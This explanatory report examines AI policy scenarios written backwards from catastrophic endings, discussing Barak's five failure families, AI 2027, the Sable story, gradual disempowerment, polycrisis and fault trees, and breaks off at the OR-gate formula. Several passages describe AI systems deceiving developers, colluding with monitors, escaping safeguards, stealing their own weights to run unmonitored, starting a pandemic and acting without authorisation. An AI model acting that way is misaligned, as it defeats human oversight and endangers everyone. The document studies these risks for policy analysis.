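# Writing AI Policy Scenarios Backwards from a Catastrophic Ending: Method, Uses and Limits as Evidence

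## What it means to build a scenario from its ending

Some writing about AI policy starts from an imagined disaster and works out how the world could have got there. The writer of such a backward scenario picks a year and an outcome, for example that by 2035 the arrival of very capable AI has gone badly for most of humanity, and asks what went wrong and when. Analysts use these scenarios to look for weak points in current policy and to show outsiders what people who worry about AI fear. The method descends from backcasting, which energy planners developed in the 1970s to work backwards from futures they wanted.

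A recent example is Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog essay that grew out of a conference lecture. It asks readers to imagine that within a decade or so the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do) has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity. The year 2030 is not meant literally and could as well be 2035 or 2040. The essay describes five overlapping families of bad outcome: people misuse AI to cause a catastrophe, AI systems escape human control, a few people seize power, authoritarian states gain the upper hand over democracies, or the world slides into a "hot mess" with no single cause. The author guesses that if AGI does turn out badly, it will be through the hot mess.

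Scenarios in the loss-of-control family depend on misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims other than those its developers or users intended. Many also involve superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Misalignment varies widely in severity, and a scenario writer has to decide how much the story needs. The essay acknowledges that current models are sometimes dishonest, disobey instructions, or follow the letter of a task but miss its point. It calls this "bounded" misalignment, meaning that a model asked to do X fails in some way connected with X. A story in which an AI secretly takes over needs a more severe kind, in which a model pretends to do X while working towards an unrelated goal, and perhaps colludes with the models assigned to monitor it. In July 2026 the essay's author thought that current models mostly do not behave this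 way, but did not rule out that more capable ones might.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes a course of events that could happen, without claiming that it will. Hughes, in a review of energy scenarios, quotes a similar dictionary definition, a "description of an imagined sequence of events". A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is, and people can later score it against what happened. "There is a 20% chance that the US government bars new AI models from general release before 2030" is a forecast. A story in which the government does so is a scenario, however vivid its details.

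Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) write in *Anticipating Impacts* that scenario writers aim for plausibility rather than prediction, because they think this sort of prediction is impossible. They also repeat a common classification of scenarios by the question each one addresses: what will happen, what can happen, or how can someone reach a specific target?

A forward scenario starts in the present, and its author repeatedly asks what happens next. Mander (2008), reviewing British energy studies, uses the word "prospective" for scenarios that look ahead in this way by extending a few key drivers. In a backward scenario, the author fixes the ending first. In the scenarios discussed here, that ending is usually a catastrophe. They fit the three questions above awkwardly because the writer asks how the world could reach a specific target that hardly anybody is aiming for.

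The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027*, was written forwards. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) report that they wrote it one period at a time and "weren't trying to reach any particular ending". People often assume it was written backwards because one of its two endings is a disaster. Kokotajlo and colleagues also say that their goal is predictive accuracy, so the document is both a scenario and, in good part, a forecast.

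### The order of building and the order of reading

A scenario built from its ending is almost always told in ordinary time order. The Windows on Theory author starts from the bad outcome and then sketches one route to it. People blame AI, fairly or not, for heavy job losses, and public opinion turns against it. Construction of data centres slows, computing power grows scarce, and companies reserve what they have for their most lucrative clients. Then a terrorist group uses AI in an attack that does significant but not catastrophic damage. The US government panics and bars the general release of all new models, so the most capable systems run only inside the laboratories and for national security. China turns away from open-source models and begins its own secret push. Each side fears the other, and eventually one believes it has a large but temporary lead and cannot resist striking first.

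A reader who saw that outline without the essay could take it for a forward scenario. The older literature is loose in the same way. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, note that some backcasters work their path back from the end state, while others outline it from the present with the end-point in mind. This report counts both as backward because in each case the author settled the ending before the middle.

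Some scenarios are only partly built from their endings. Kieslich and colleagues recruited news consumers, content creators and technology developers in the European Union and analysed stories from 119 of them. Each participant wrote about 300 words, set five years ahead, on how generative AI could harm the news environment. The story had to end badly, but participants chose the harm. The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* is another such case, since Kokotajlo and colleagues added that branch to show a better way for things to end.

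The order in which a scenario was built matters most when someone treats its ending as a finding. If Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their procedure correctly, they reached the bad ending of *AI 2027* through a long series of judgements about what would happen next. Readers can learn something from that ending about where those judgements lead, though how much weight it deserves is a separate question. In a backward scenario, the author chooses the catastrophe at the start, so its appearance on the last page is no evidence that it will occur. Anything the author has discovered is in the events leading up to it. A finished text rarely shows which way its author worked, so readers mostly have to rely on being told.

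### Backcasting and the futures people wanted

In *Energy Strategy*, the physicist Amory Lovins (1976) compared two paths for American energy policy over the following fifty years. The "hard" path roughly extrapolated the recent past. Most official projections showed annual energy demand rising from about 75 quadrillion British thermal units to between 130 and 170 by 2000. In Lovins's sketch of that future, the country would have 450 to 800 nuclear reactors and 500 to 800 huge coal-fired power stations by that year. He complained that this sort of planning "peers myopically forward, one power station at a time".

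For the alternative, Lovins started with an economy that by 2025 would meet virtually all its energy needs from renewable sources, matched in scale to the jobs people wanted done. Then he asked what the country had to do, and when, to reach it. His answer combined much more efficient use of energy, which held demand in 2000 to about 95 quadrillion units, with sparing use of fossil fuels during the transition. Working backwards also affected small choices, including some that a planner looking only at the next few winters would have no particular reason to consider. Lovins argued that a town installing district heating should use hot-water tanks on a neighbourhood scale, because neighbourhood solar collectors could later heat the same tanks.

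Lovins thought that money and years spent on either path would put the other out of reach. His essay describes both a feared future and a desired one, but he reached the feared one by projecting trends forward and reasoned backward only from the desired one.

John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982). It involves setting policy goals, then determining how they could be met. He turned Lovins's approach into a six-step sequence centred on a model of the economy in its final state. The results were meant for comparing the feasibility and consequences of different futures, and he was firm that they were not a blueprint. In *Futures under glass* (1990), Robinson extended the method to environment and development problems and to changes 20 to 100 years away. He also remarked that backcasting could be used to study undesirable futures and how to avoid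 them, which is the use relevant to this report.

Most later work kept to hopeful endings. Wilson and colleagues describe four usual steps, which are to define the problem, construct a desirable future, trace the trajectories that connect it to the present, and identify actions to begin with. They found that researchers had paid less attention to the last step and that backcasting was often only weakly linked to present policy. This bias carried over into AI. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) reports on a one-day workshop that the research organisation RAND held in Washington in June 2024. Twelve participants, including two former members of Congress, received two visions of human flourishing with AI in 2045 and had to explain what people did between 2025 and 2030 to bring it about, how later events played out, and which surprises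 helped or got in the way. The organisers deliberately left out doomsday scenarios, and they call backcasting "explicitly normative", a method for exploring hopeful outcomes. Kok (2011), however, describes backcasting scenarios as mostly either "preferable and optimistic, or disagreeable and pessimistic".

### When the ending is one to avoid

Working back from a bad ending takes much the same steps as working back from a good one, but the result is different. When people want the ending, the path back to the present can be a plan that sets out who must do what by which date. In the hot mess, the companies ration computing power to earn money and the government restricts new models out of fear, and neither is trying to start a war. An analyst who works back from that war identifies its causes, decisions that somebody could have made differently, and warning signs, which are observable events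 that should be more common on the way to the ending than otherwise. In the essay, the ban on general release is one such decision, and news that a laboratory's internal model has acted in the outside world without authorization is a possible warning sign.

A feared ending is also logically harder to work with than a desired one. Somebody who wants a renewable energy system needs only one path that works, while somebody who wants to prevent a catastrophe has to worry about every path that leads there. Closing one path may do little good if the others stay open, and it can even do harm. Windows on Theory gives this as a reason for considering several scenarios together. In its example, restricting the best models to trusted parties might reduce misuse by terrorists but would also help a small group that wanted to concentrate power. A single backward scenario, however careful, cannot show that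 kind of conflict.

Time horizons have shrunk as well. Robinson's horizon of 20 to 100 years gave deliberate choices time to overcome current trends, which was much of the case for backcasting. The Windows on Theory post focuses on the next five to ten years because uncertainty about AI grows so quickly after that. Over so short a period, many of the laws and institutions in the scenario will be the ones that exist now. This probably makes the causes easier to recognise, but the shorter horizon leaves less time to act on them.

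Other fields also use methods that start from failure. In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and lists the reasons. Safety engineers draw fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of earlier events could cause a failure. RAND's "Day After" exercises put officials into a future crisis, then return them to the present to decide what to do about it.

The reverse stress test in banking is perhaps the clearest example of a scenario built from its ending. In an ordinary stress test, a bank picks a shock, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and calculates its losses. In a reverse stress test, the bank assumes that it has already failed, because it is insolvent or cannot pay its creditors, and searches for shocks that would be enough to cause that failure. This prevents it from choosing a shock it already knows it will survive. Regulators took up the idea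 after the 2008 financial crisis, when it had become clear that many banks had been testing themselves against rather mild shocks.

### A general feel for how things could go wrong

People who write backward scenarios often say they are offering a general sense of how things could go wrong, not a prediction. On a charitable reading, they are making a claim about the mechanism behind the events, though the disclaimer can sound evasive. The Windows on Theory author calls the hot-mess story a rough outline of one potential scenario, and is not committed to a terrorist attack, let alone one that follows a shortage of computing power. The claim is that several setbacks, none of them catastrophic alone, can combine to leave rival powers secretive and afraid of each other. The author compares this to the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict. A reader could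 accept this claim while rejecting every event in the outline, so disputing it requires an argument about the mechanism, such as that governments usually correct course after the smaller shocks.

The disclaimer applies only to the story. The author also says in the essay that things will more likely than not go well, and guesses that a bad outcome would be a hot mess. These are loose judgements of likelihood, and the story is not the evidence for them.

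Kokotajlo and colleagues, by contrast, complain that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", and they made theirs concrete so that people could check years later who had been right. The complaint is fair when a scenario offers only a general feel, because if none of the events in the hot-mess outline takes place, its author has not been shown wrong about anything. But that author is free to choose details that make a mechanism easy to follow, even where a duller sequence of events would be more likely.

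## Choosing the purpose and the ending

That freedom is more useful for some purposes than for others. People build scenarios to find causes, test a policy, rehearse a response, inform readers or estimate a risk, and an ending that works well for one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another.

### What the scenario is for

An analyst looking for causes needs an ending more specific than "AI goes badly", one that particular decisions could have led to. If the ending is a war that starts because one government believes its lead in AI is about to expire, the analyst can examine how someone estimated that lead and why someone chose to keep the research secret. Most of the detail belongs in the years before the disaster, and the disaster itself may need only a paragraph.

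An author who wants to test a policy needs an ending that the policy might or might not prevent, and has to leave the policy out of the story. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of futures for British officials, assumes no policy response from the UK government. Officials can then add a policy of their own and ask what it would change. The story also needs detail about whatever the policy acts on. To test a tax on AI profits, for example, the author has to describe who earns them.

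In a rehearsal, the disaster must still be unfolding, or the players have nothing to decide. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, includes a suitable moment. Attackers have compromised thousands of American servers, and the authorities can contain the breach only by shutting down infrastructure, which would cause billions in collateral damage. Players would need to know who owns the servers and who has the authority to switch them off, but would need much less detail about how AI became so good at hacking.

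A writer who wants to inform the public needs an ending that people can picture, with few complications on the way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would kill everybody, and three chapters tell the story of one such AI, Sable. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, they call the setup "plausible and easy to write". They chose the near future because a later date would have meant inventing more technology, and they expect real events to be stranger and harder to follow. They describe their story as "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Choosing plausibility over realism is reasonable when writing for general readers, but it doesn't suit an analyst who wants to know which safeguard would fail first.

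A single story is least useful when the purpose is to estimate a risk. An estimate needs an ending defined clearly enough that people could agree whether it had happened, and it has to cover every route to that ending, including the dull ones. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, describes one attempt by Clarke and colleagues, who mapped 26 factors that influence the probability of an existential catastrophe, each with its own sub-model. The group considers this approach fragile because so much work has to be right at the start.

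Many authors aim only to show that a catastrophe is plausible. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) compares his work to NASA's study of how a space mission could fail. NASA looks for failures plausible enough to deserve attention, without arguing that any of them will happen.

### Barak's five families

Boaz Barak, who wrote the Windows on Theory essay, is a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard and writes that his opinions represent neither. He is looking for causes and also wants readers to check any proposed remedy against several bad outcomes at once. His five families (misuse, loss of control, concentration of power, a shift towards authoritarian states, and the hot mess) are useful for this because they call for different remedies.

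On misuse, he separates hacking from biological weapons. He expects AI to help defenders of computer systems more than attackers in the long run. Once code takes little effort to write, developers no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing bugs, and a hospital that could never afford security staff can have AI agents watching its network all night. He therefore considers getting AI to defenders at least as important as keeping it from attackers. He is less sure about biology. Biological attackers also need materials and equipment, but a lack of information holds them back more than it does with other weapons of mass destruction, and open models keep improving. He sees models' refusals to answer dangerous questions as a way to gain time for better screening of DNA orders, earlier detection of viruses and faster vaccines.

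For loss of control, Barak treats AI systems that help build their successors as one continuous process and models their level of misalignment with a differential equation. He doubts that the rate of change would be exactly zero, so he expects misalignment to either grow or shrink as the systems improve. He thinks developers can make it shrink through investment and careful execution, without any new discovery, though he says this remains to be seen.

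Barak's discussion of concentrated power focuses on whether democracy survives. If it does, he thinks a permanent underclass is untenable, because voters in widespread economic pain would force the government to respond. But a government could replace officials with AI systems that never leak, blow the whistle or resign, and legislatures and courts have been slower than the executive to adapt to AI. Barak would give strong AI to oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens. On authoritarian states, he notes that China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. He thinks export controls gain some time, but the main remedy is to build more capacity at home and among allies.

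The hot mess is a catch-all that Barak describes as a combination of "none of the above" and "all of the above". It includes milder versions of the other families: safety incidents that frighten people without killing many, inequality that stops short of creating a permanent underclass, and nuclear powers that fear AI will soon make their arsenals useless. Policy may also swing between rapid deployment and popular backlash, so that society blocks self-driving cars while armies rush autonomous weapons into use. Barak guesses that a bad outcome would take this form, but he gives no probability.

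Barak thinks the remedies for different families conflict most clearly over whether to control AI or distribute it. Limits on the best models could hinder terrorists but also help a small ruling group. Controls on open-source releases and research findings raise the same problem, because the defence against concentrated power is to spread AI widely and expose what governments and laboratories do with it. A pause in AI development could also backfire. If companies stopped training new models but kept selling old ones, they might compete even harder for customers before training resumed. A pause might also protect today's leading laboratories from newcomers, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested a bomb.

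Barak is open about his leanings. He worries about remedies that cede control to a "good" AI, reduce competition among AI providers or reserve advanced AI for a few. He wants restrictions to be narrow and to address measurable risks, and he defends "iterative deployment", which means releasing state-of-the-art models widely and learning from their use. These views suit his employer, OpenAI, which earns money by selling wide access to its models. That doesn't make them wrong, and Barak also supports research on verifying a pause and considers a verified pause an option. But in his hot-mess outline, a government ban on general release is one of the steps towards war, and an author who favoured such bans would probably have chosen a different step.

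### Three endings and what drops out of view

#### A sudden takeover

Kraus (2025) summarises the Sable story in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book. The AI gets past its safeguards, secretly steals its own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and runs a copy that nobody monitors. It gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. People desperate for a cure give it computing power and physical resources, and it improves itself into a true superintelligence. Microscopic self-replicating factories follow, then power plants and solar panels across the Earth.

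An ending like this has a culprit, a sequence of distinct events and a result that nobody could dispute, but the scenario leaves out how the rest of the world would react. Kraus points out that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no country has meaningful AI regulation. Intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. Before anyone built such a system, job losses, deepfake scams or a bioterrorism incident could easily have alarmed the public and led to new laws.

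Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial answer. They say that Sable's route is an arbitrary one among many with the same endpoint, that ten or a hundred stories would convince people better, and that their case rests on the arguments elsewhere in the book. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they explain that they held the AI back because a faster leap to superintelligence, though entirely plausible, would have felt less so in fiction. This answers complaints about details but not the objection that the story leaves out the public's reaction, because if alarm and regulation can interrupt the process, the routes do not all lead to the same place. Kraus reports their reply that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", and observes that such a sweeping claim would need a book of its own.

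Barak also accepts that a takeover is possible but finds the route in *AI 2027* much more realistic than Sable's. *AI 2027* relies less on a sudden jump in ability and more on a chain of increasingly capable systems inside believable institutions, and it leaves more time for warning signs.

#### A slow loss of influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe in which no AI ever seizes power. They observe that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour about 60%, so human wants and human work drive most of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who cooperate. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that dependence fades, and so does much of the reason to keep people content. A state funded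 by taxes on AI companies may treat its citizens as some oil states do, because it no longer needs their productivity.

The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while losing influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford food or energy in a booming economy. It also explains why obvious remedies may only move the problem. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it solves the immediate economic problem, but citizens come to depend on the state for their living at the same time as it stops needing them.

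A scenario writer who picks this ending has no last day to work back from. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly says that gradual loss of control in general has no single causal agent or defining event. Much of the work of managing it is therefore downstream, in how society absorbs AI and whether people's basic needs are met.

This ending also includes little organised resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that speeds the decline but none that slows it. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when depositors who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives. The criticism is a little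 unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that companies that profit from replacing workers will spend some of the profit on shaping policy and opinion. But their account mainly describes strikes, protests and elections losing their force, so an analyst who adopts the ending unchanged will probably overlook the years in which people could still have stopped the process.

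#### Crises that compound

Bales breaks his polycrisis into three claims: AI causes several distinct harms, the harms interact, and the total is large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Interaction makes the combined harm much greater than the sum of the separate harms. For example, if disinformation alone would do 2 units of harm and cyberattacks alone 3, the two together would do much more than 5.

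This could happen because some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with the rest. Bales describes four ways. Inequality and unemployment may cause unrest and leave the state less able to act. Repeated emergencies may exhaust institutions, as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities may not feel the damage, so they may not use their power to stop it. And disinformation may prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

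He starts from a world much like the present one, in which power is still spread among many people and institutions, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. From there he sees three routes to catastrophe: extreme concentration of power, a gradual handover of decisions to AI, and a takeover. He thinks a takeover is easier in a society weakened by other crises, so Sable's ending could be the last stage of a polycrisis.

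Bales deliberately sets aside developments that might make things better, such as AI strengthening cyber defence (which Barak expects), a dramatic accident leading to careful regulation, or AI making governments more capable. This is fair for his purpose, which is to understand the cases that go most wrong, but the result cannot be used to estimate a probability. An analyst who turned it into a story would have to restore these possibilities and add dates and an order of events, because Bales describes only mechanisms.

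The choice among these endings largely determines which remedies look important. An analyst working back from Sable will study the security of model weights and biological laboratories, or whether to build systems like Sable at all. Kulveit and colleagues want to strengthen democratic control and measure things like the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Bales tentatively suggests limiting concentrations of power and protecting society's capacity to respond. A government could do a lot to prepare for one of these endings and still be poorly prepared for the other two.

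### One ending or a contrasting set

The usual answer is to write several futures and test the same policy in each, but the number of possible futures grows very quickly with each added uncertainty. Convergence Analysis shows that two uncertainties with three values each give nine scenarios, which a person can reason through. Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law had parameters that combined in 486 ways. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 parameters, which gave 15,116,544 combinations, and used expert surveys and a computer to reduce them to four scenarios. Treating each uncertainty separately would be easier but can mislead. For example, somebody might prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, but reverse that preference on learning that alignment is easy.

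The Government Office for Science built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. They picked five factors that were both important and highly uncertain and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Checking every outcome against every other removed the incoherent combinations and left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

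For the 2026 update, the office worked with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It separated job losses from adoption, which gave six uncertainties: capability, distribution and access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. The team rewrote every scenario and rated each on a five-point scale for each uncertainty. It also added a scenario with new themes, Augmented Growth, to give the set a better balance of good and bad.

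| Scenario | AI by 2030 | A main source of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | A market correction and little economic benefit |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Widespread malicious use, as attack outpaces defence |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Difficulty in confirming that countries follow shared safety standards |
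| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Mass displacement of office workers, with profits going largely abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Systems with concealed goals gain significant control over critical systems |

Even Take-Off stops before any catastrophe. Its AI systems could cause severe harm by 2030, but the scenario leaves open whether they do. This ending suits officials because it leaves them decisions to make, but it gives analysts less material for tracing the causes of a catastrophe.

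The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 parameters and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, which gave 512 possible combinations. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised them using comments from 20 outside experts, none of them directly from industry. The published set has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off) with two endings each. Arms Race gained its second ending because reviewers thought rivalry between states could also lead to a long stand-off, not only to open conflict.

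The two endings of Plateau depend on whether a single training run succeeds. In 2027, a leading company stakes everything on the run, which uses five times more computing power than any public model has used. In "A bright winter", the run disappoints, investors pull out, and people get cheap, useful AI at a pace they can cope with. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. A rival soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download, hackers strip out its safeguards, and a wave of automated attacks hits shops, logistics networks and local governments. The better technical result leads to the worse outcome, which would be hard to show with only one ending.

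A set of scenarios can show how a policy's merits depend on the future. In this pair, freely downloadable models help keep prices low in the first winter after the boom but arm criminals in the other, so a ban looks harmful in one ending and prudent in the other. A set is also harder to mistake for a prediction, because its futures contradict one another.

In return, these methods explain less. The British method treats poor global cooperation as a setting chosen before the scenario is written, whereas somebody working back from a war would have to find out why cooperation broke down. Both sets also depend on judgements about what to leave out. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse. It did not think these unlikely, but considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted a manageable number of scenarios. A ban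 on such models will therefore look better against this set than it should. The British assumption of no government response creates a similar problem. The office acknowledges that public trust could be among the most important influences on adoption, especially if distrust led the government to intervene, but such interventions are outside its scope.

Neither organisation gives likelihoods, and a reader who sees five futures side by side may well treat them as equally probable. Scenarios also become outdated at different rates. The Centre for Future Generations finished its text in April 2025, and in its Plateau scenario, general-purpose agents still struggle with long tasks as progress levels off in 2026. The Government Office for Science reports that the software tasks AI could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Somebody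 has to retire or rewrite scenarios as they become outdated.

One ending worked out thoroughly is probably more useful for finding causes than five sketches. To test a policy, writers can use two endings with opposite policy implications, such as a terrorist attack using an open model and a coup by the few people who control a closed one. Together, these would reveal most of what a single ending would miss.

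### Signs of a badly chosen ending

Some endings are too vague to trace back to causes. Barak's "hot mess", a combination of everything and nothing, could follow from almost any history until he adds the war. One can check an ending by asking two people separately whether it has happened in a given imagined world. If they disagree, the ending needs to be more specific. "Humanity has lost its influence" becomes usable once the author says, for example, that AI systems make most large companies' major decisions without review and that no election in ten years has changed how those decisions are made. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of roughly this kind, though they concede that nobody yet knows where the critical thresholds are.

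An ending is also suspicious when it fits a remedy the author already preferred. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt work that could lead to superintelligence, and in their story almost nothing else could help. Barak wants AI spread widely, and his outline makes a restriction one of the causes of war. They may not have reasoned backwards from their remedies, since people who believe in a danger naturally recommend what they think would prevent it. An author can test for the problem by writing a second ending in which the favoured remedy does harm. If that is easy, the case for the remedy probably depended too much on the choice of the first ending.

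An ending can also be so total that no policy matters. If a scenario ends after Sable has outgrown every human institution, an official could reasonably conclude that the subject is outside their responsibility. Ending the scenario earlier often helps. Kraus finds several places in the same story where people could have acted. Researchers could have reacted when Sable began "thinking in a new language" that they couldn't interpret, and better security might have stopped it from stealing its weights or reaching the biological laboratories. An analyst could end the scenario with the theft of the weights and leave out the later events. Smaller disasters deserve study in any case, because they can leave a society less able to handle a larger one or, as Convergence Analysis notes, frighten it into preparing.

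## Working back from the ending to the present

Once the ending is fixed, the author asks what must have been true just before it. Some answers are causes that had to be present together, and others are alternatives, any one of which would have been enough. The author sorts them, asks the same question about each, and keeps going until every branch reaches something already true today. The author then goes over the result twice, once to mark who could have acted at each step and once to mark what outsiders could have seen.

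Barak's hot-mess outline is a convenient example because it is short and runs forwards, from job losses to a first strike. In reverse, it starts with the strike, followed by a belief in a temporary lead, secret programmes in both countries, the American ban on releasing new models, the limited attack that set off the panic, and finally the background of job losses and scarce computing power. Barak does not divide the outline into smaller steps, so several of the causes below are additions to it.

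### Stating the ending

Safety engineers have worked out the backward procedure in most detail. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) sets out eight steps. In the first five, before drawing the fault tree, the analyst settles the objective, the ending (which engineers call the "top event"), the scope, the level of detail and the ground rules. According to NASA, analysts define the top event wrongly "a surprising number of times" because they assume they know what the decision-maker wants and don't check. To prevent this, NASA recommends writing down criteria. For example, if a cooling system needs two of its three pumps to run for 12 hours, it has failed when two pumps don't start or don't last that long.

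Barak's outline closes with a temptation to strike first that is "too strong to resist", but a temptation is hard to date or confirm. A more usable ending would be: "By the end of 2035, the United States or China has launched a large armed attack on the other without being attacked first." This wording deliberately omits the motive. If the ending said that a country attacked because it feared losing its lead in AI, it would settle the first question in advance and exclude every other reason for a first strike. The wording does include wars unrelated to AI, such as one over territory. An author can exclude these but should say so at the start.

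### Taking small steps

NASA's advice for the next stage is to "think myopically". If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate cause is that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it, not that the water company has cut off the supply. The analyst checks the tap first, then the pipe behind it, then the valve behind that. Small steps stop the analyst from jumping to a favourite explanation and missing the causes in between. In the example scenario, the equivalent jump would be to say that the ban on new models caused the war.

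Just before the strike, three things must be true: the leaders of one country think attacking now is better than waiting, they have the means to attack, and nobody who could stop the order does so. These conditions are joined by AND because the strike requires all three.

In Barak's outline, leaders prefer to attack now because they believe that their AI and robotics have given them a large advantage that will not last. To believe this, they need an estimate of their own progress, an estimate of the rival's, and some reason to expect the rival to catch up, none of which has to be accurate. Secrecy matters because it makes it hard for either government to check its guesses about the other.

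The Chinese programme goes secret in response to the American one. Barak adds that rumours circulate about the power of the hidden American models. One or two incidents in which such a model acts in the outside world without authorisation seem to confirm them. If the Chinese leadership thought the hidden models were ordinary, it would have less reason to race.

One step further back, the US government withholds new models after the attack. Barak gives the government a second motive, which is that commercial AI uses computing power it wants for itself. He doesn't say whether either motive would have been enough alone, so the analyst has to join them with AND or OR, or mark the question as open.

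The attack requires a group that wants to carry it out, a model that can help, and a target with weak defences. The panic requires the attack, and probably also a public that already dislikes AI. Here the branches begin to reach the present. Some groups would like to carry out such attacks, openly available models keep improving, and Barak observes that fear or dislike of AI already unites American voters across party lines. If a branch stops before it reaches a present fact, the author has made an assumption and should label it as one.

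The table shows the chain after both marking passes.

| Reading back | What it needed | Who could have acted | What outsiders might have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strike | A preference for attacking now, the means, and nobody stopping the order | Leaders, advisers, military commanders | Forces on higher alert |
| Belief in a temporary lead | Estimates of both sides' progress and an expectation that the rival will catch up | Intelligence agencies, negotiators | Officials talking about a closing window |
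| Secret programmes on both sides | Hidden American models, rumours about them, a Chinese decision to match them | Both governments, the laboratories | Chinese developers ceasing to release open models |
| Models withheld from the public | An attack, a panic, perhaps a government short of computing power | The White House, Congress, courts, AI companies | Emergency orders, new models that nobody outside can use |
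| Limited attack | A willing group, a capable model, weak defences | AI companies, DNA suppliers, network operators | Foiled attempts, suspicious orders |
| Hostile public, scarce computing power | Job losses blamed on AI, slower construction of data centres | Legislators, employers, local planners | Polls, refused permits, rising prices for AI |

Some items in the last column are poor warning signs. Polls could turn against AI in many futures, including pleasant ones, so a bad poll is weak evidence that this war is coming. An end to Chinese open releases is more informative, though Chinese companies might also close their models to make money from them. An analyst would have more reason to worry if the releases ended within months of an American ban and without a commercial explanation.

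The column on who could have acted is useful only if it reflects what those people knew at the time. A senator voting on emergency powers a week after an attack does not know that the vote will lead to war, but could plausibly ask for the powers to have an expiry date.

### Other causes, and ways to break a link

At each step, the author should look for another cause that would have had the same effect. For example, companies short of computing power might stop serving even their most lucrative clients and keep their best models for their own research, without any attack or government order. Frontier AI would still end up hidden inside a few laboratories.

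To break this link, Barak would combine iterative deployment with close monitoring of how people use the models. In his example, a North Korean intelligence officer would be much less inclined to try using an American model for something illicit if the attempt could expose the whole plan than if the worst outcome were a refusal. Barak also argues that national security and the training of new models are the riskiest uses of AI, so a government that trusts a model for those should be able to make it safe enough for the public. He concedes that a model with a billion users faces different attacks from one in a closed facility, but he thinks failures in a closed facility are more likely to go unnoticed.

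The argument about the officer is good, but it applies only to models that a company runs on its own computers, because nobody monitors a model that a terrorist has downloaded. Monitoring also doesn't help when a company withholds its model because it lacks the computing power to serve it. Blocking that route to the ending would take more data centres or a rule about access.

The strike could also have a different immediate cause. Barak describes nuclear powers that fear for their arsenals, and one of them might strike while its weapons can still get through the other side's defences. A country that believes it is falling behind could have this motive without a secret AI programme of its own or an American ban.

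Suppose the two governments agreed to inspect each other's data centres. Barak warns that a cheat might disguise training a new model as running an old one. If inspections worked, each side would know more about the other's progress and would find it harder to keep believing in a brief, decisive lead. But a frightened nuclear power could also learn from the inspections that its rival's new defences will be ready next spring. The author will notice this conflict only if the scenario includes both branches.

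Earlier links in the chain suggest less dramatic remedies. Screening DNA orders would put a physical barrier in front of an attacker who has expert advice from an AI. Barak also wants governments to share the economic gains, and expects growth to pay for a larger safety net. He thinks the hot mess becomes much more likely if most people bear the costs while a few enjoy the profits. These measures would do some good even if the rest of the chain is wrong, which is a reason to prefer them to measures that would help only in this scenario.

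### Fault trees and their arithmetic

A fault tree is a diagram of the same reasoning. The ending is at the top, its immediate causes are below it, and a symbol called a gate shows how the causes combine. An AND gate means that every cause must occur, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

For an AND gate, the analyst multiplies:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

For an OR gate, the analyst adds and then subtracts the overlap, so as not to count it twice:

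P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

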